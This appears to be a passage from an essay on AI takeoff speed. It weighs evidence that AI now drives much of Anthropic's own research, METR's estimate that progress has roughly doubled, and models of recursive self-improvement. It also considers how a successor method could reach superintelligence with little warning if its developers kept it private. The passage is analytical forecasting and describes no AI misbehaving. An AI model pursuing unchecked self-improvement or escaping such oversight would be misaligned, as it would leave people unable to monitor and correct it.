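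Anthropic graded the work from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that no standard method exists for such measurements, and that using AI to evaluate AI's work has its own risks. The 26% covers work that humans still supervise inside one company, so it isn't comparable to Davidson's starting point for timing takeoff, which is when AI could readily take over a fifth of cognitive tasks across the whole economy.

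There are fewer figures for other developers. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people decide what to study. It also says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

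Revenue gives a rough idea of how much everyone else uses these systems. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* puts the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at \$100 billion a year, around a thousandth of the world economy. That is a large market, but its small share of the economy suggests that language models have yet to take over most of the world's work.

### Whether research is going faster

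AI could do a quarter of the research without speeding up progress, if people used the time it saved them to check its work. Anthropic has committed to extra precautions once AI doubles the company's pace of research progress. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster but that it didn't believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

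A month later, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked a harder question. They wanted to know when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed. Let $A$ be the efficiency of the algorithms, $\dot{A}$ the rate at which it improves, and $C$ the capability of the AI. An elasticity $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the percentage change in $Y$ that follows from a 1% change in $X$. Progress sustains its own acceleration when

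$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term measures how past improvements affect the search for new ones. It is usually well below 1, because the easiest ideas are found first. The product measures the feedback through AI, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. If the first term were 0.4, the product would have to exceed 0.6 for the sum to exceed 1.

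Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people and chips, each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they think it is rising. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point would make research about four times as productive ($1.15^{10}$), and a 9% gain would make it about 2.4 times as productive ($1.09^{10}$). On these figures, AI was helping research a great deal, but not enough to reach the threshold.

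Newer evidence suggests that Anthropic's pace has since doubled, or had already doubled by then. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November by the independent research group METR, draws on 11 weeks of examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-defined tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

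METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the current speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If progress is twice as fast as before, half of it is extra, and AI accounts for 80% of that half, or roughly 40% of all progress. AI's share would be about 18% if the speed-up were only 1.3 times, and about 53% if it were three times. On these estimates, Anthropic would be somewhere in the first half of the automation stage for its own research.

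The main weakness of this evidence is that outsiders can't check it. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details could show other developers how to go faster, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that even the public estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and that including other laboratories' models lowers the figure to 1.4. The tests also favour tasks with clear answers, and progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison.

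A doubled pace is compatible with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic has kept adding chips and staff, so its research can speed up even if the feedback isn't strong enough to sustain itself. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about them several times during the assessment and isn't confident in that conclusion.

#### How much faster the researchers must be

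Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms. If algorithms supplied half of the original pace and compute growth hasn't changed, algorithms must now advance three times as fast to double the overall pace. If they supplied two thirds, they must advance 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3.

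She then assumes that finding better algorithms depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments. If that computing power stayed fixed, doubling the output would take four times the labour, and tripling it would take nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She arrives at a speed-up for researchers of about tenfold, and says that substantially more or less is plausible.

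In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported working about 12 times as fast with the latest internal model. Cotra finds it striking that this figure agrees with her own estimate. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Cotra's estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour mattered more, a smaller boost to researchers would explain the same doubling.

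The result surprised Greenblatt, a leading gradualist. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Even if the automation stage ended that quickly, language models would still have had one, since people have watched them take over programming for several years.

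Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to in the near future, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

### What one method can prove

Greenblatt counts the heavy investment in AI so far as evidence of roughly 2:1 for the gradual view. Someone who expects weak versions of a technology to be valuable would predict such investment long before superintelligence. Views like Byrnes's imply almost nothing about it, and Yudkowsky expected earlier AI to have little economic effect.

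Such a ratio multiplies the odds a person started with. Someone who gave the gradual view odds of 1:4, or 20%, should move to 2:4, or 33%. Someone who started at 1:1, or 50%, should move to 2:1, or 67%. At 1:99, the probability rises only from 1% to 2%, and Greenblatt says the update makes little difference to people who were already very confident.

Byrnes answers that his theory makes no predictions about the market for language models. If he is right, the likelihood ratio for his view should be close to 1:1 and the odds should stay where they were. But a theory that makes no prediction can still become less probable relative to one whose prediction was correct. Suppose heavy investment had an 80% chance under the gradual view, and someone with no theory about language models would have given it 60%. The ratio would then be 4:3 in favor of the gradual view, and its odds would rise from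 1:4 to 1:3.

Part of the disagreement comes from grouping different views together as "sudden". Suppose someone gives 40% to a gradual stage on every realistic route, 40% to Byrnes's view, and 20% to the view that no AI has much economic effect before takeoff. Suppose also that the observed investment had a probability of 80% under each of the first two views and 20% under the third. After the observation, the probabilities of the three views are about 47%, 47% and 6%. The odds of the gradual view against the two sudden views combined have risen by a factor of 4/3, but its odds against Byrnes's view haven't changed.

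The same applies to newer figures. The rise in the share of research led by Claude from 1% to 26% is excellent evidence that language models have an automation stage. But Byrnes already accepts that they have one, so additional figures like this don't each multiply the odds against his view.

A single example is also limited evidence. Suppose someone starts out thinking that every possible fraction of methods with an automation stage is equally likely. After learning that one method has this stage, they should give the next method a 2 in 3 chance of having it, but the chance that the next five all have it is only 2 in 7.

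The automation record of language models is weak evidence about their successors, because language models are not a random sample of methods. A method that is useful while still crude attracts money early and becomes dominant, while one that does nothing until it is nearly finished would stay obscure. So the first method to become a large industry was likely to have useful early versions, whatever other methods are like.

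The record is more informative about developers than about new methods. Developers sold partly capable systems as soon as customers would pay for them, and also used them in their own research. Greenblatt assumes that developers of a new method would do the same, and that assumption now has much better support. The history of Claude doesn't show whether a crude version of the new method would be good enough to use, because that depends on the method.

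### If language models find their successor

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects another architecture to improve on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, and he suggests using AI to help find it. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus interprets the remark as a sign that Altman has become less confident in scaling. Finding such an architecture is also a plausible way for the language-model era to end. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain from the LSTM to the Transformer at a factor of 352, so another gain of that size would be close to the 400-fold jump that Greenblatt considers possible but unlikely.

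Current models may not be suited to this kind of discovery. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that they are good at predicting within an existing framework and poor at replacing it with a simpler one. A system trained on nineteenth-century measurements of electricity and magnetism might have predicted them perfectly, but would never have arrived at Maxwell's equations or radio. The essay's conclusion applies less well when people supply the framework and agents test thousands of variants of it. According to McCandlish's summary of METR's conclusions, AI also cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

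If agents find the successor, language models will have gone through an automation stage before superintelligence. The successor's own stage could be much shorter than if people had developed it. At Byrnes's highest guess of 30 person-years, the work would take a hundred researchers nearly four months. It would take them only 11 days if each worked ten times as fast, as Cotra estimates for Anthropic, and experiments didn't delay them.

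Greenblatt's thousandfold efficiency gap would also close sooner. If automated research tripled the pace, closing it would take one year instead of three. His conclusion could still hold, but the automation stage would be at the short end of his range.

People would still get some warning, because they would know that research had become very fast and that laboratories were looking for new methods. Developers could respond by slowing down, and Anthropic has begun to do so in a small way. It moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research that makes later models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the original date or the waiting period. Fourteen days is also a short time to learn how a new kind of AI behaves, though it is longer than the 11 days in the calculation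 above.

### If developers join the new method to language models

A new method might never compete with language models, because developers could combine the two. In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt suggested that combining them would smooth out the takeoff, and he expects adding human data to do the same. He has in mind imitation training that uses $10^{26}$ operations, 5,000 times the computation Byrnes expects all of brain-like training to take. A commenter under the same essay put the cost of $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations at about \$200,000, so the imitation training would cost around \$67 million. A large laboratory could afford that, though a small team might struggle to.

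A system that combined a language model with a new learning method would start with the language model's skills and improve from there. Customers would see a better version of a product they already used, as they did when developers added reinforcement learning to chatbots. The automation stage would continue, and people's experience with language models would remain relevant. This is the most reassuring way a successor might arrive, but it depends on the two methods working well together. If the new method did nearly all the useful learning, developers might drop the language model, and its slower progress would no longer limit how fast the system improved.

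#### Alexander's argument

Scott Alexander reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone combines the methods. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he responds to people who say that danger is far away because language models can't become generally intelligent. He grants the premise and asks how new the next method would have to be. It would very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning. Critics such as Yann LeCun think the field went wrong with language models, which descend from the 2017 Transformer.

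He then estimates the wait for an equally large advance using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Nine years have passed since the Transformer, so his middle estimate is nine more. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it is sixteen. In the usual form of the rule, if $T$ years have passed, the chance of waiting more than another $t$ years is

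$$\frac{T}{T+t}$$

The chance that no comparable advance comes in the next $t$ years falls to 75% when $t$ is a third of $T$, the time since the last one. There is therefore a 25% chance that the next Transformer-sized advance comes within three years, and the same chance that the next one as large as deep learning comes within about five. People who expect language models to succeed think they will take roughly that long. Alexander regards these times as upper bounds, because the number of researchers is growing and AI is starting to help them.

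He also doubts that the new method would need years of development. The Transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling it up, and the large computers now exist. He expects laboratories not to pursue other methods as long as language models keep improving with scale. If that stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try proposals they already have, after which scaling will continue from where it left off. He says a new method would most likely start "wherever LLMs stop working, going at the same rate".

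Lindy's law is crude, and its estimate depends on which past event one counts from, but the argument works well against complacency about dates. Someone who thinks a new method is needed can't conclude from that alone that the method is decades away.

Alexander uses the existing computers to show that there will be little delay, but those computers also remove much of the reason to expect the trend to continue smoothly. During the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT, people could watch the method improve, from GPT-2's rambling paragraphs to systems that could hold a conversation. If a laboratory can give the next method enough chips to train a brain-sized network straight away, there will be no such period of gradual improvement.

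If laboratories neglect other methods until language models stall, those methods may be far below their potential when billions of dollars arrive, leaving room for a jump. Christiano also expects jumps when money suddenly moves into a neglected area. The expectation of "the same rate" is extrapolated from earlier changes of method, but the last large change also changed the rate, since the Transformer gained more from each increase in computation than the LSTM had.

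### If it arrives separately

People outside the language-model laboratories could also develop the successor. The commenter who priced the computation thought $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations might be about what a human brain performs in a lifetime, and expected the cost to fall from \$200,000 to about \$30,000 in five years. Many groups can afford experiments of that size, so the method could mature without a large investor noticing.

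By the time a new method leads to superintelligence, language models might do half of all office work. The world would then have had an automation stage, but the new method might not go through one itself. If it worked on ten chips, the data centres other companies had built for language models would be an overhang, and its developers could rent or buy time in them at once. The method would have to wait for more chips only if it already needed the largest computers, as Greenblatt expects.

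The earlier automation by language models would have some value as a warning. Governments would have regulators who understood AI, companies would have procedures for monitoring agents, and the public would take the idea of superintelligence more seriously. But people would learn little from it about when the new method would arrive or how it would behave. If the new method's developers also kept it to themselves until it was superintelligent, as Byrnes expects, the public might see nothing of it in advance.

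### What the developers of other methods plan

Several well-funded companies are already trying to replace language models or add what they lack. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that has given way to an age of research "again, just with big computers". In 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence to go to superintelligence in a "straight shot", without selling products along the way. A method developed under such a plan could skip its automation stage even if its early versions were useful.

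Sutskever has since become less committed to going straight for superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the plan might change, partly because the work could take a long time and partly because he saw value in people seeing powerful AI out in the world. He expected to release the system gradually even if the company kept to the plan. A gradual release would give people time to adapt, but if it began only once the system was superintelligent, it would come too late to provide an automation stage before superintelligence.

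LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, is building world models, which learn to predict what will happen in an environment and how an action would change it. His design predicts an abstract summary of a scene and ignores details such as individual pixels. A robot using an early version moved objects it had never seen before. Other developers' world models already generate realistic images and help to train self-driving cars, and Google DeepMind is working on them too. Christiano would expect modest early products like these. Byrnes could reply that his view also allows for them, since none of them does much intellectual work.

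David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI should learn mainly from its own experience instead of from human data. They expect such learning to take AI beyond what people know, but they note that experience in the physical world takes time. A new drug still needs trials, however quickly an AI designs it. They think this delay may act as a natural brake on self-improvement. The brake would be strongest for a learner that needs a lot of physical experience, and would do little to slow one that could learn mathematics, programming and AI research on a computer.
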